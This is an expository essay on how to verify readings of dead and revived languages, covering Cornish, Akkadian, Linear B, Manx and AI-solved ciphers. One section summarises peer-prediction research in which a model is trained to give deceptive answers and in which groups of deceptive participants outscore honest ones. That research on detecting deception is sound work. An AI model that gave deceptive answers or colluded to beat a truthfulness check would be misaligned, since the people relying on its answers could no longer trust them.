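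In *The Spelling of Revived Cornish*, Williams objects to George's approach on grounds that go beyond individual sounds. If a spelling depends on a theory of pronunciation, an error in the theory becomes an error in every textbook, and people won't want to replace the textbooks. A regularised manuscript spelling carries less of this risk because it stays close to what scribes wrote even if ideas about the sounds change.

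### The vowel in "world"

One of the disputed sounds is the third vowel from the table of Celtic words. By 1700 *bys*, "world", had become *bêz*, with the same vowel as *mêz*, "out". George thinks the two vowels were still distinct in Middle Cornish. Williams thinks they had merged by the thirteenth century, before the great plays were written, and that scribes kept using an old-fashioned *y*.

George counted spellings in the Middle Cornish texts. His figures give these shares:

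| Words | *y* | *ey* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to thee", "month", "price", "sacrifice" | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| "world", "time", "length", "mind" | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| "out", "near", "width", "profit", "peace" | 0% | 4% | 96% |

Only 6 of the 482 spellings in the middle row have a plain *e*. If the scribes had pronounced "world" and "out" with the same vowel, they would probably have mixed up the spellings more often. Poets also rhymed "world" with words like "to thee" and hardly ever with words like "out".

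The rhymes alone would fit equally well if the vowel of "world" had merged with the *i* of "month", so George has to account for them by saying that poets had too few true rhymes for *i*. His better argument is that "month" was still *mîz* in Late Cornish, while "world" had become *bêz*. If the two vowels had merged, later speakers could not have known which words to change.

Williams can point out that spelling often lags behind speech, as with the *k* that English speakers still write in "knight". The spelling *ey* is also not a reliable sign of a separate vowel, because some scribes used it to mark length. But "month" and "out" have long vowels too, and *ey* is much rarer in those groups. George seems to have the better case for "world" and "time".

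His case is weaker for words like "day", which scribes spelled both *dyth* and *deth*. He attributes the variation to a sound change in progress that reached different words at different times. Bernard Deacon, who favours Late Cornish, notes in *Angels dancing on pins* that the share of *e* or *ey* spellings doesn't rise steadily. In George's tables, it is 19 to 28 per cent for such words in the three fourteenth-century plays. In two later plays from about the same time as each other, it is only 7 per cent in *Bewnans Ke* but about 70 per cent in *Beunans Meriasek*. Differences between scribes may explain this better than a gradual change in speech.

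Deacon also looked at six place names that contain the word for "dry", which George thought was still changing in the Middle Cornish period. Their earliest spellings, from 1284 to 1361, all have *e*. This is good evidence that "dry" changed early, but it doesn't show that "world" did. If anything, it fits George's idea that each word changed at its own time.

George's figures also contradicted some of his own spellings. He concluded in 2018 that the Kernewek Kemmyn spelling of the word for "necessity" should have been *rys* rather than *res*.

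### The dictionary of 1993

George's dictionary, the *Gerlyver Kernewek Kemmyn*, contained about 9,000 entries in his new spelling. Mills (1999), in *Reconstructive Phonology and Contrastive Lexicology*, called the phonology behind it "academically unsound" and argued that many of the dictionary's new words and English translations conflicted with traditional usage. Williams's website, in Gwiasva Golvan's *Cornish Studies Seven*, quotes harsher passages from the article, including the charge that George's data don't match the manuscripts. Williams was a party to the dispute and chose the quotations, but the charge is serious because anyone with the manuscripts can check it.

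A second article, *Cornish Lexicography in the Twentieth Century* (Mills 1999), gives examples of dictionaries departing from the record. A medieval play has *universite* for "university", but George's dictionary gives the newly coined *pennskol*. An older invention shows how reconstruction can go wrong. In the 1920s someone recorded the dialect word *lew* as meaning "music". A later glossary lists both *lew* and *muzzick* as words for kinds of mist, so the first record was probably a misunderstanding. Revivalists looked for a Welsh relative, settled on *eilio*, "to compose", and built from it *ylow*, now the usual Cornish word for "music". One supposed match can't show a regular correspondence, so the method could not have exposed the mistake.

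George had already defended his system in 1997, in a book with Paul Dunbar that answered 26 criticisms from Williams. Davies-Deacon reprints the book's summary. George conceded one sound change outright, dated several others much later than Williams did, and called three points "not proven". He called the complaints about his etymologies and database exaggerated but did not quite deny them. George and Dunbar also claimed that almost all fluent speakers preferred his spelling, which is a good reason to keep it but not evidence about Middle Cornish.

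Mills objected that the designer of a new system should have to prove it right, instead of leaving others to prove it wrong. Who has the burden of proof affects the result a great deal when evidence is thin, because "not proven" is a successful defence for George if his critics must prove their case, but counts against him if he must prove his.

### Agreeing on a spelling without agreeing on the past

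Rhythm and length left fewer traces in the spelling than the vowel in "world" did. Williams thinks Cornish had replaced its Celtic rhythm with an English one before the earliest Middle Cornish texts. George first dated that change to about 1600 and later denied that it happened. Bock, in *What the fuss is all about*, finds problems with both accounts. If the rhythm never changed, it is hard to explain why writers after 1600 marked so many formerly long vowels as short. If it changed as Williams describes, speakers should have lost the difference between long and short *n*. But Late Cornish has *dn* almost exactly where the long *n* had been, as in *pedn*, so speakers must still have distinguished the two. With no native speakers to interview, Bock considers both theories possible.

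*Bewnans Ke* was discovered after George and Williams had published their systems, so it provided new evidence. It spells the "world" words with *y* 51 times and with *e* twice. George's theory predicts this because it holds that the vowel was still distinct, and Williams's theory allows it because it holds that scribes were conservative. A discovery can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect it to show different things, as supporters and critics of Saussure did.

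Part of the disagreement was about whether the old spellings or the old sounds mattered more, which historians can't settle from manuscripts. Davies-Deacon points out that all the camps claimed to be authentic, but some meant faithful to the spellings and others meant faithful to the sounds.

By then public bodies wanted a single spelling for schools and road signs. Language groups negotiated a Standard Written Form, with a Norwegian linguist as arbiter, and finished it in 2008. It allows *penn* or *pedn* for "head" and *bys* or *bes* for "world", depending on whether the writer prefers Middle or Late Cornish. This let people agree on how to write "world" without agreeing on when its vowel had changed. The Language Board was "profoundly disappointed" and kept Kernewek Kemmyn for its own publications. Deacon helped broker the deal, but in *Has the Standard Written Form of Cornish failed* he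 complains that the Late forms, which were supposed to have equal status, have almost vanished from teaching materials and signs.

### Moriori and its close relative

Moriori, the language of the Chatham Islands east of New Zealand, lost its last native speaker in the early twentieth century. An article in The Conversation describes a project to write a grammar from what survives, including a small 1889 dictionary, a set of stories and an 1862 petition. Māori, its closest relative, is still spoken and has much of the same grammar and vocabulary. If a Moriori sentence contains an unfamiliar word, a Māori speaker may well recognise it.

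Costa's warning about leaning too heavily on the relatives of Myaamia applies here. Moriori had 15 ways of saying "the", more than any other Polynesian language. If the texts had been shorter and shown only a few, a linguist relying on Māori would have had no reason to suspect there were more. The texts may also reflect Māori influence. Two Māori tribes had invaded the islands and enslaved many Moriori decades before the petition, so a form that matches Māori could be inherited or recently borrowed.

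Some knowledge of Moriori is probably gone, such as the order of its adjectives. English speakers say "little brown dog" and not "brown little dog", though few were taught the rule. Nobody can recover the Moriori order unless a Moriori text happens to put two adjectives together. Children who learn the language from adults will settle on an order anyway, most likely that of Māori or English.

### Language models as historical linguists

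Researchers have started to ask language models for the kind of judgment that a historical linguist makes. Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Agent-based models for the evolution of morphological alternation patterns*, studied how languages end up with pairs like "go" and "went". At the company Sakana AI, they simulated small communities, typically of 20 speakers with 1,000 words each, who picked up forms from one another over 2,000 rounds. They then needed someone to judge whether the resulting languages looked natural, but human experts would have been too slow and expensive for hundreds of simulations.

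Their substitute, the "AI Historical Linguist", is a debate between two models. One studies sample words and rates the system from 1 (very implausible) to 4 (very plausible). The other criticises the assessment and gives its own rating. They repeat this until their scores are close, usually within three rounds. A full evaluation costs about 25 cents.

Kulanthaivelu and Sproat checked the judge by giving it real word forms from Latin, Italian, French, Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian. It rated them highly, but often because it recognised the language. So they disguised each language by swapping its sounds one for one, which hides the words but keeps the grammatical patterns. When Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed and Claude Sonnet 4 criticised, all six undisguised languages scored at least 3 in every run, but Italian was the only disguised language that did.

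The clearest example of the problem is Estonian, which distinguishes three lengths of consonant, a rare feature. The judge accepted this feature when the language was identified as Estonian but flagged it as suspicious when it wasn't. Such a judge might well mark down a language with 15 words for "the".

The fairest comparison is between simulated languages and disguised real ones, since the judge can't simply look up either. The disguised languages generally did better, and the judge reasonably criticized many of the simulated ones for having far too many pairs like "go" and "went". But some simulated languages scored about as well as some disguised real ones. The judge also sometimes noticed that disguised Finnish resembled Finnish's relatives, so the disguise wasn't perfect. Scores for simulations with the standard settings were noisy, averaging 2.62 with a standard deviation of 0.61,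 so most of the differences between settings could be chance.

This check used languages known to be real and didn't compare the judge's ratings with those of human historical linguists. Even a perfect score would show only that the judge can tell natural languages from unnatural ones. George's and Williams's reconstructions of Cornish could both pass, because a language could easily have worked either way.

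## Agreement between independent readers

Ken George and Nicholas Williams studied the same Cornish manuscripts and came to different conclusions, so at least one must be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two scholars who agree may both be right, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have learned the same mistake. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London set up a test in which scholars had no chance to persuade each other.

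### Four sealed translations

By then a few people believed they could read Akkadian, the long-dead language of Assyria and Babylonia. Others doubted it because a single sign of its script, cuneiform, could stand for several syllables, which they thought would let a translator find almost anything in a text.

William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography, proposed a way to answer the doubters. Sir Henry Rawlinson, a leading decipherer, was about to publish translations of several inscriptions. Talbot argued that if other scholars endorsed them afterwards, doubters would attribute the agreement to Rawlinson's influence. So Talbot translated one of the inscriptions before Rawlinson's version was published and sent his translation to the Royal Asiatic Society in a sealed packet. His letter appears in the society's record of the test, in *The Journal of the Royal Asiatic Society of Great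 Britain and Ireland* (1861).

The inscription describes the deeds of Tiglath-Pileser I, an Assyrian king of around 1100 BC. At the society's request, Rawlinson, the Irish clergyman Edward Hincks and the Franco-German scholar Julius Oppert also sent in sealed translations. Rawlinson translated the whole text and Talbot most of it. Hincks, who received his copy late, translated 28 of the 54 paragraphs, and Oppert translated 21 from his own, poorer copy.

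Three examiners opened the packets in May 1857 and compared the versions passage by passage, which required no knowledge of Akkadian. The translations agreed closely in their general sense and sometimes word for word. Where they differed a lot, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful. Horace Wilson, the society's president, then went through the text paragraph by paragraph. One paragraph names 39 countries, and the three translators who covered it clearly differ on only two or three of them. All four translators gave 641 years as the age of a decayed temple.

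Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One examiner noted that the scribe had used signs for numbers instead of spelling them out, so a translator could get "641" right without knowing the words around it. Wilson pointed out that the names matched partly because the translators used sound values that Rawlinson and Hincks had already proposed. If one of those values had been wrong, all the translators would have misspelled the same names in the same way.

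The agreement on whole passages is much better evidence. Wrong sound values would mostly have produced nonsense, and four people interpreting nonsense would be unlikely to have invented the same campaigns and temples. Wilson concluded that the test had established the values of the signs with near certainty, but the meaning of many words was still uncertain.

### Marking the translators

Scholars know far more Akkadian now, so a modern translation, Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, can serve as an answer key for the 1857 versions.

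| Passage | Rawlinson | Talbot | Hincks | Oppert | Modern translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals the king killed by the river Khabur | 10 buffaloes | 10 *amsi* (left untranslated) | 4 elephants | – | 10 elephants |
| "Fifty" under the new temple | 50 feet deep | 50 palms deep | 50 buried tablets | 50 buried cylinders | 50 layers of brick |
| Paragraph after the list of conquests | hunting trips left out of the account | attack on a city that withheld tribute | pursuit of countries that withheld tribute | – | campaigns left out of the account |
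| Foreign trees | planted in groves | used for carpentry | – | – | planted in orchards |
| Name of a god | Vul | Yem | Iv | Ao | Adad |

Only Hincks recognised that the text mentioned elephants, although he got their number wrong. The translators split two against two on the temple passage, so a vote would not have settled the reading. Rawlinson and Talbot correctly read the passage as giving a depth, while Hincks and Oppert independently misread it as saying that fifty objects were buried.

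The paragraph about tribute is the most instructive because Talbot and Hincks agreed on it and were both wrong. Rawlinson, who called it a very difficult paragraph, came closer. The likely cause of the shared error is the word *mādātu*, "numerous", which looks very much like the word for "tribute" that the scribe had used in the previous sentence. That resemblance could lead two people who had no contact with each other to make the same mistake.

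### A tablet with pictures

A stronger kind of agreement helped confirm the decipherment of Linear B, a script found on clay tablets in Crete and mainland Greece. In 1952 Michael Ventris, an English architect, concluded that its language was an early form of Greek. He had no bilingual text to work from. Critics could make the same objection as the sceptics of Akkadian, that his spelling rules were loose. The script leaves out many consonants, so the Greek word *depas*, a kind of vessel, appears as *di-pa*.

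In 1953 Carl Blegen, who had excavated the palace at Pylos, tried Ventris's sound values on a tablet from there that Ventris hadn't used. The scribe had drawn each object beside its description. The values gave *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods", beside three-legged cauldrons, and *qe-to-ro-we*, *ti-ri-jo-we* and *a-no-we* beside vessels with four handles, three handles and none. A Greek scholar can recognise those last three words as "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless".

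A second philologist might have agreed with Ventris because both knew Greek and were looking for it. That bias couldn't have affected the drawings, since a scribe made them more than 3,000 years before Ventris had a theory. As with the Hittite tablets and Saussure's lost consonants, the evidence came from outside the work being tested. The tablet directly tests only the signs in those words, but the same signs occur in many other words, so an error in one would have spoiled those readings too.

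### How much text is enough

If one reading makes sense, could a completely different one make sense too? The American mathematician Claude Shannon answered this for ciphers in 1949.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair them up, and each pairing is a possible key. Picking one of that many keys takes 88.4 bits of information (yes-or-no choices), which is the *key entropy*. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the *redundancy* per letter. Shannon's *unicity distance* is the length of text beyond which only one key is expected to yield sense:

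**Unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters**

Each extra letter of text eliminates most of the wrong keys that had produced sensible English until then. With n letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is 2^(88.4 − 3.2n). That is about 22 million for 20 letters, 0.4 for 28 letters, and one in 800 billion for 40 letters. So a readable solution to a 20-letter message can be completely wrong, while a readable solution to a 40-letter message is almost certainly right.

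The formula assumes that the solver knows the language and the type of cipher. More complicated ciphers need more text. A cipher with 200 signs, each of which can stand for any letter, has a key entropy of 200 × 4.7, or 940 bits, and a unicity distance of about 294 signs.

### The ciphers of autumn 2026

These numbers matter because people have recently used AI to solve dozens of historical ciphers, including many that no expert had been able to read. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model took six hours, and Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

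Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Church didn't believe the result at first. He was convinced because the solution could be tested mechanically, and a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent text that fitted the history. This is Shannon's argument. If the cipher resembled the invented one with 200 signs, two dozen lines of 15 signs each would already exceed its unicity distance.

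The argument supports the reading of the whole letter better than it supports the reading of each word. Military ciphers of the time often had special signs for whole words or place names. If such a sign occurs only once, only the surrounding sentence limits what it can mean, and a report that puts a regiment in the wrong town is still coherent. Catching that error would require other records of where the troops were.

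The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that the model worked from one blurry scan and did both the transcription and the codebreaking, which are normally jobs for different specialists. A model doing both might transcribe a smudged sign to fit a likely word. This is unlikely to have produced an entirely false letter, because even if one sign in ten could be read in two ways, the unicity distance of the invented cipher would rise only from 294 signs to 303. But it could easily hide a mistake in a single name, which a second person might find by transcribing the scan without seeing the solution.

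Church spent some evenings going over the solution and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. As with a sudoku, checking the solution is far easier than finding it. An even better test would be to try the key on a letter the model had never seen, written in the same cipher, much as Blegen did with the Pylos tablet.

Short texts are riskier. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The cipher is two lines of numbers, and the first reader to comment linked to an attempted refutation. Two lines would be plenty to determine the solution of a simple substitution cipher in ordinary English, but solvers often allow odd spellings, abbreviations or a few words of Latin. If that halved the redundancy, simple substitution would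 need 55 letters instead of 28, and the cipher with 200 signs would need nearly 600.

Tomokiyo said that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, but he expects some to remain unsolved for years because there is too little data to work with. The historian Benjamin Breen, who has used models to decode seventeenth-century letters, takes a similar view. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he writes that the most important thing about a problem is whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution.

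### When two readers share a mistake

Most questions about a dead language have no answer key, so people fall back on asking several readers. Agreement among them is weaker evidence that an answer is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two readers are each right 80 per cent of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of questions. Both are wrong on 4 per cent, and they pick the same wrong answer in a tenth of those cases, or 0.4 per cent of all questions. Now suppose they share the same mistake on 10 per cent of questions, perhaps because they used the same dictionary. For their accuracy to stay at 80 per cent, each must be right on eight-ninths of the remaining questions.

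| | Independent errors | Same mistake on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 71.1% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| They agree | 64.4% | 81.2% |
| Right when they agree | 99.4% | 87.6% |

Readers who share a mistake agree more often, which makes them look more reliable, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. This may have happened with the Livonian judges.

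Adding a third reader makes the difference larger. A unanimous answer is right 99.98 per cent of the time if all three readers make independent errors, but only 86.3 per cent of the time if they share the mistake, which is slightly less than with two readers. The rate falls because the third reader sometimes makes an error and disagrees with a correct answer, but never disagrees with the shared mistake.

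### Predicting what others will say

A question in the 1982 SAT, the American university entrance test, asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius. The person who set the question got it wrong, and a majority vote would very likely have got it wrong too, because the obvious answer is three.

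Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction, which may do better in such cases. Qiu and colleagues explain it with the circle puzzle in their slides on this work. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, while someone who believes it is three will expect others to agree. So a person who can't do the mathematics could ask Alice and Bob for their own answers and for a guess at each other's. If Alice predicts Bob's answer correctly and Bob fails to predict hers, she is probably better informed.

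This simple version is easy to cheat. Alice can predict Bob honestly and give a random answer herself, which he won't be able to guess. The full method therefore leaves the predicting to a separate model. This predictor estimates how likely Bob's answer is, first without seeing Alice's answer and then after seeing it. Alice's score is

**log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log P(Bob's answer)**

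If her answer raises the predictor's estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, she scores 2 (using logarithms to base 2). If it lowers the estimate to 5 per cent, she scores −1. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores, without anyone supplying the correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone else is honest and all participants and predictors start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Real people and models don't start with the same beliefs, but a second proof shows that honesty is still close to the best strategy if the group is large and varied enough. Neither proof covers participants who collude.

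The experiments used 37,079 questions and mostly small models from 2024. In one, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then retrained it with peer prediction scores as the reward, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters.

A weak predictor can work well because it relies heavily on what the participants tell it, so a misleading answer does a lot of damage to its estimate and earns a low score. A strong predictor can often work out the answer alone. Qiu and colleagues also measured how closely three methods tracked whether individual answers were correct, where 0 means no relation:

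| Size of predictor or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The figures are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but the pattern is still worrying. With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones, and an ordinary LLM judge got the best result in the table. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several predictors on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. That is sensible, but the method still needs an answer key, and the predictor that does best on those tasks may not do best on tasks without one.

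How well peer prediction scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across areas of mathematics, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80, compared with 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that people and models differ more in their starting beliefs outside the sciences. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the method on a dead language.

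The method also doesn't fully solve the problem of majorities. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a lone deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. A much smaller predictor worked better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Panels of models

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) ranks models without human labels. A group of models writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers. The system gives more weight to judges that agree with the other judges and to questions on which the models' scores differ. When Apartsin and Aperstein ranked 13 models on science questions with known answers, this weighting raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.88 to 0.95.

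Weighting judges by agreement copes well with judges that are bad in unrelated ways. When the researchers added six judges that gave random scores to a panel of four, the weighted result barely got worse, because random scores don't agree with anything. The method can fail when bad judges share an error. In a panel of four good judges and five with the same error, the five formed the consensus and received all the weight, which reversed the ranking. Weighting by agreement would also have counted against Hincks for recognising the elephants.

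Apartsin and Aperstein rely on judges from different companies to keep errors independent, but their own results give some reason to doubt that this is enough. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded 573 answers to science questions and gave identical verdicts on every one. The paper presents this as capable judges independently converging on the truth. But the judges' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.86 with the answer key, so all three departed from the key on the same answers.

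The published figures imply that all three judges disagreed with the key on 13 answers. They rejected eight that were marked right in the key and accepted five that were marked wrong. If each judge had disagreed with the key on 13 answers independently of the others, the expected number of answers on which all three disagreed with it would be about 0.007.

The five accepted answers could be correct but worded in a way that the key didn't list. That explanation works less well for the eight rejected answers, which did match the key. Either the key was wrong or three models from three companies made the same mistake, and someone who knows the science would have to read the answers to find out which.

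### What consistency can and can't prove

In 1857 four translators read the same god's name in four different ways. A reader who knew no Akkadian could have concluded that at least three of them were wrong, since the name had only one correct reading in that passage. All four were wrong. The name is written with a sign that stands for the whole word, so they could learn little from its spelling.

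The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for any pair of judges, without an answer key. If they disagree on 30 per cent of questions that have a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 30 per cent, and the worse judge must be wrong at least 15 per cent of the time. If they never disagree, the minimum is zero, but they could still both be wrong on every question.

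The same limit applies to checks of one model against itself, such as the consistency test that Feng and colleagues proposed for LLM judges.

Suppose two models translate "I hope" into Manx as *s'treisht lhiam*, the phrase that Lewin could not find in the traditional language. If both learned their Manx mainly from modern learners, they would agree on this phrase whether or not Maddrell's grandparents ever used it, so their agreement is no evidence of traditional use. A phrase that occurs in both the eighteenth-century Bible and the recordings of the last speakers has much stronger support, because neither source depends on modern learners.

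## How errors became normal usage in revived languages

If the old speakers never said *s'treisht lhiam*, modern speakers must have got it from somewhere else. Lewin traced the origins of this phrase and many similar forms in modern Manx. He took his examples from texts written since the mid-twentieth century and from online videos of fluent speakers, all of whom had learned Manx as teenagers or adults. He compared them with the eighteenth-century Bible, sermons and transcripts of the last native speakers. He judged from two decades in the Manx-speaking community that the forms were reasonably common or typical of a wider trend. He didn't count them, so his study is better evidence of where the forms came from than of how many people use them.

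### Where the new forms came from

Substrate influence means the traces that learners' first language leaves in the language they revive. English speakers mark a contrast by stressing a pronoun, as in "Is *he* tired?" Traditional Manx instead replaced the plain word for "he", *eh*, with an emphatic form, *eshyn*. In one video lesson, a speaker says they are tired, and the other person asks about somebody else, *Vel eh skee jiu?* (literally "is he tired today?"). The person asking stresses *eh*, where traditional Manx would have had *eshyn*. Lewin suggests that the course may not have taught the emphatic forms yet. The written question is correct Manx, so anyone checking only a transcript would miss the problem.

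A form that sounds English may predate the revival. Many present-day speakers drop the *r* at the end of a syllable, as most people in England do. But the last native speakers sometimes dropped it too, and a scholar noticed this in 1894.

Purists replaced some English words that Manx had used for centuries. Traditional Manx generally used the English word "back" for returning, even in the Bible, which has *er jeet back* ("had come back"). Many speakers now say *er-ash*, whose close relatives in Irish and Scottish Gaelic mean "back". But *er-ash* already existed in Manx with narrower meanings, such as flourishing or coming to light after being lost. Someone who says *haink mee er-ash* today means "I came back", but an eighteenth-century listener might have understood something closer to "I turned up after going missing".

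Other constructions are new but sound very Gaelic. The Manx for "I hope", *s'treisht lhiam*, literally means "is hope with me". Gaelic languages express many feelings this way, but none of them commonly does so for hope. Irish speakers say instead that they "have an eye". *S'treisht lhiam* isn't in Douglas Fargher's 1979 dictionary, so it probably became established later. A similar form appears earlier, in a 1966 preface by Robert Thomson, a scholar of the Celtic languages. Thomson wrote in Manx that he had tried to remove the old errors from a textbook without introducing new ones, and that he hoped he had succeeded, using *s'treisht* for "it is hoped".

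Some writers restore features that Manx had lost. In Irish, "listening" is *ag éisteacht*, literally "at listening". Manx kept only the *g*, attached to the front of verbs that begin with a vowel, as in *geaishtagh*. By the eighteenth century people also used this *g* in constructions where "at" had never belonged, and Lewin argues that leaving it out had probably become ungrammatical. In 1969 Thomson left it out. He wrote *cha nodmayd obbal*, "we cannot deny", where traditional Manx would have had *gobbal*. (What he couldn't deny was that the book he was introducing contained errors.)

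Learners also extend genuine patterns too far. Manx can express "only" with a negative verb and *agh*, "but", much as English uses "but" in "it is but the third hour". It also has *cha nee*, "it is not", used to move part of a sentence to the front for emphasis. Combining them gives *cha nee agh*, "it is only", which looks grammatical. Lewin searched the digitised traditional texts and found no example. His modern example comes from a book he published in 2010.

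Spelling misleads people as well. Manx spelling follows English conventions, but not consistently, as Lewin (2020) describes in *‘An English Monstrosity’?*. The letters *ay* can stand for at least six different vowels, which may be why many speakers say *maynrey*, "happy", with a long *a*. They could also have got it from J. J. Kneen's 1938 pronouncing dictionary, which gives "mahnra". Lewin has also heard people confuse *Mian* ("Matthew"), which sounds roughly like "MY-un", and *mian* ("desire"), which sounds roughly like "MEE-un".

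### A wrong rule for "I met a man"

Kneen was also the first in a line of writers who gave a wrong rule for *quail*, the word for "to meet" in "he came to meet the king". English has a few prepositions with a noun inside them, such as "for the sake of". With a pronoun, the noun takes a possessive, so people say "for his sake". *Quail* works in much the same way. It comes from a phrase meaning "in the meeting of":

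- *quail y ree*, "to meet the king" (literally "in-meeting the king")
- *nyn guail*, "to meet them" (literally "in-their-meeting")

In Manx, the possessive replaces the noun, so a sentence never needs both. Kneen (1931), in *A Grammar of the Manx Language*, used both when he translated "I met a man" as *Haink mee ny whaiyl dooinney*. *Ny whaiyl* already means "to meet him", so the sentence literally means "I came in his meeting a man", which is about as odd as "for his sake the king" in English.

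*Prepositional nominals in Manx Gaelic* (Wheeler, 2016) describes twenty expressions of this general kind and explains that the *n* of *ny* is all that remains of a word for "in". Someone who met *ny whaiyl* often enough could easily mistake *ny* for a fixed part of the preposition.

Kneen's grammar carried a lot of authority. Oxford University Press published it under the auspices of Tynwald, the Manx parliament. In 1966 the revised edition of Edmund Goodwin's *First Lessons in Manx* listed the forms for "to meet me", "to meet you" and so on, and stated that the word had no simple form. Thomson hoped he had removed the old errors from this textbook. In 1979 Fargher added to the rule by making the possessive match the person met, with one form for a man and another for a woman. In 2008 Jennifer Kewley Draskau's *Practical Manx* repeated Kneen's sentence about meeting a man, letter for letter.

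The rule then spread into stories and conversation, where people changed it further. Lewin found all of these:

| Modern Manx | Word for word | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| *quail Illiam y Radlagh* | in-meeting William Radcliffe | traditional usage |
| *ny whaiyl ymmodee sleih* | in-his-meeting many people | the reference books |
| *quail rish yn Gaaue* | in-meeting with the Blacksmith | perhaps influenced by another Manx expression, "meet with" |
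| *nyn guaiyl ry cheilley* | in-our-meeting with one another | a mixture |

Under Fargher's version of the rule, the second example needed "their" instead of "his", so the writer didn't follow the wrong rule correctly either. The third example comes from an interview with Bernard and Joan Caine. Whoever said it had met the Blacksmith, John Kneen, who was one of the last native speakers, lived to be over 100, and could have corrected the sentence.

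Learners normally make a language more regular, but this rule made Manx less regular. No other Manx preposition behaves like this, and none in Irish or Scottish Gaelic does. A learner who relied on analogy would have got *quail* right, so only the authority of the books can explain why the rule lasted from 1931 to 2008. Anyone who doubted one book and checked another would have found the same rule. The repeated example sentence suggests that later writers relied on earlier ones, directly or indirectly. If so, their agreement on the rule added very little evidence for it.

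The correct construction had always been in the Bible, as *quail y ree* in the Second Book of Samuel, but a reader would have had to notice it, remember the rule and trust the Bible over the grammar book. Fewer people had the chance from the 1970s, because teachers turned to everyday speech and modern writing, and many learners found religious texts dry.

### What searchable texts exposed

A searchable text makes this kind of check easy. Someone who searches the Bible for *quail* can see which words follow it and spot the mistake within minutes. The Manx Bible went online with the English text beside it. Restored recordings of native speakers came out on CD with transcripts in 2003 and later appeared on YouTube. The Manx Corpus now covers texts from the seventeenth century to the present. Lewin wrote in *Misconceptions about my work*, a letter to a newspaper, that digital access had allowed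 people to rediscover words, idioms and grammatical rules.

Lewin was replying to George Broderick, another scholar of Manx, who had accused him and Rob Teare of pushing to bring back "Bible Manx". Lewin denied this, saying that the corpus lets speakers make their own choices and that Teare had also added works by Fargher and other leading revivalists. These additions make the corpus a fairer picture of Manx, but anyone using it to judge whether a phrase is correct has to check the dates of the texts. If a phrase occurs only in texts from after 1950, an earlier learner may just have made the same mistake.

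Searching the texts has also corrected scholars' mistakes. Several scholars believed that Manx had largely lost its grammatical gender, but *Grammatical gender in Manx* found that the texts often keep the expected feminine pronouns and consonant changes. In his dictionary, Fargher made *ellan*, "island", masculine, as it is in Irish and Scottish Gaelic, and noted that it was feminine in late Manx. According to Lewin, all the known evidence shows that it was also feminine in the eighteenth century, so Fargher's correction was unnecessary.

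Older texts can also show that a form speakers regard as a mistake has a precedent. McNulty (2024), in *Cre'n sorçh dy Ghaelg t'ou loayrt nish?* ("What kind of Manx are you speaking now?"), asked people to rate several ways of talking about the future, including one that uses *goll dy*, "going to", as English does. People rated it clearly worse and less Manx than the alternatives, and some blamed it on children at the Manx-language primary school. But the construction occurs in earlier Manx texts. Apparently it fell out of use and young speakers reinvented it under the influence of English. Meanwhile, many speakers use *s'treisht lhiam* without questioning it. Speakers identify mistakes partly by their resemblance to English, so they can reject attested forms and accept invented ones.

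### What survived by ear

Some features of traditional Manx reached today's speakers even though the standard spelling doesn't show them. Native speakers often put a faint *d* before a final *n*, so that *shen*, "that", sounded a little like "shedn". Lewin (2023), in *Preocclusion in Manx*, found written evidence of this only in certain nineteenth-century folksong manuscripts. A learner working only from printed Manx would be very unlikely to say "shedn", but plenty of present-day speakers do, because enthusiasts who had spent time with the last native speakers passed it on to their students.

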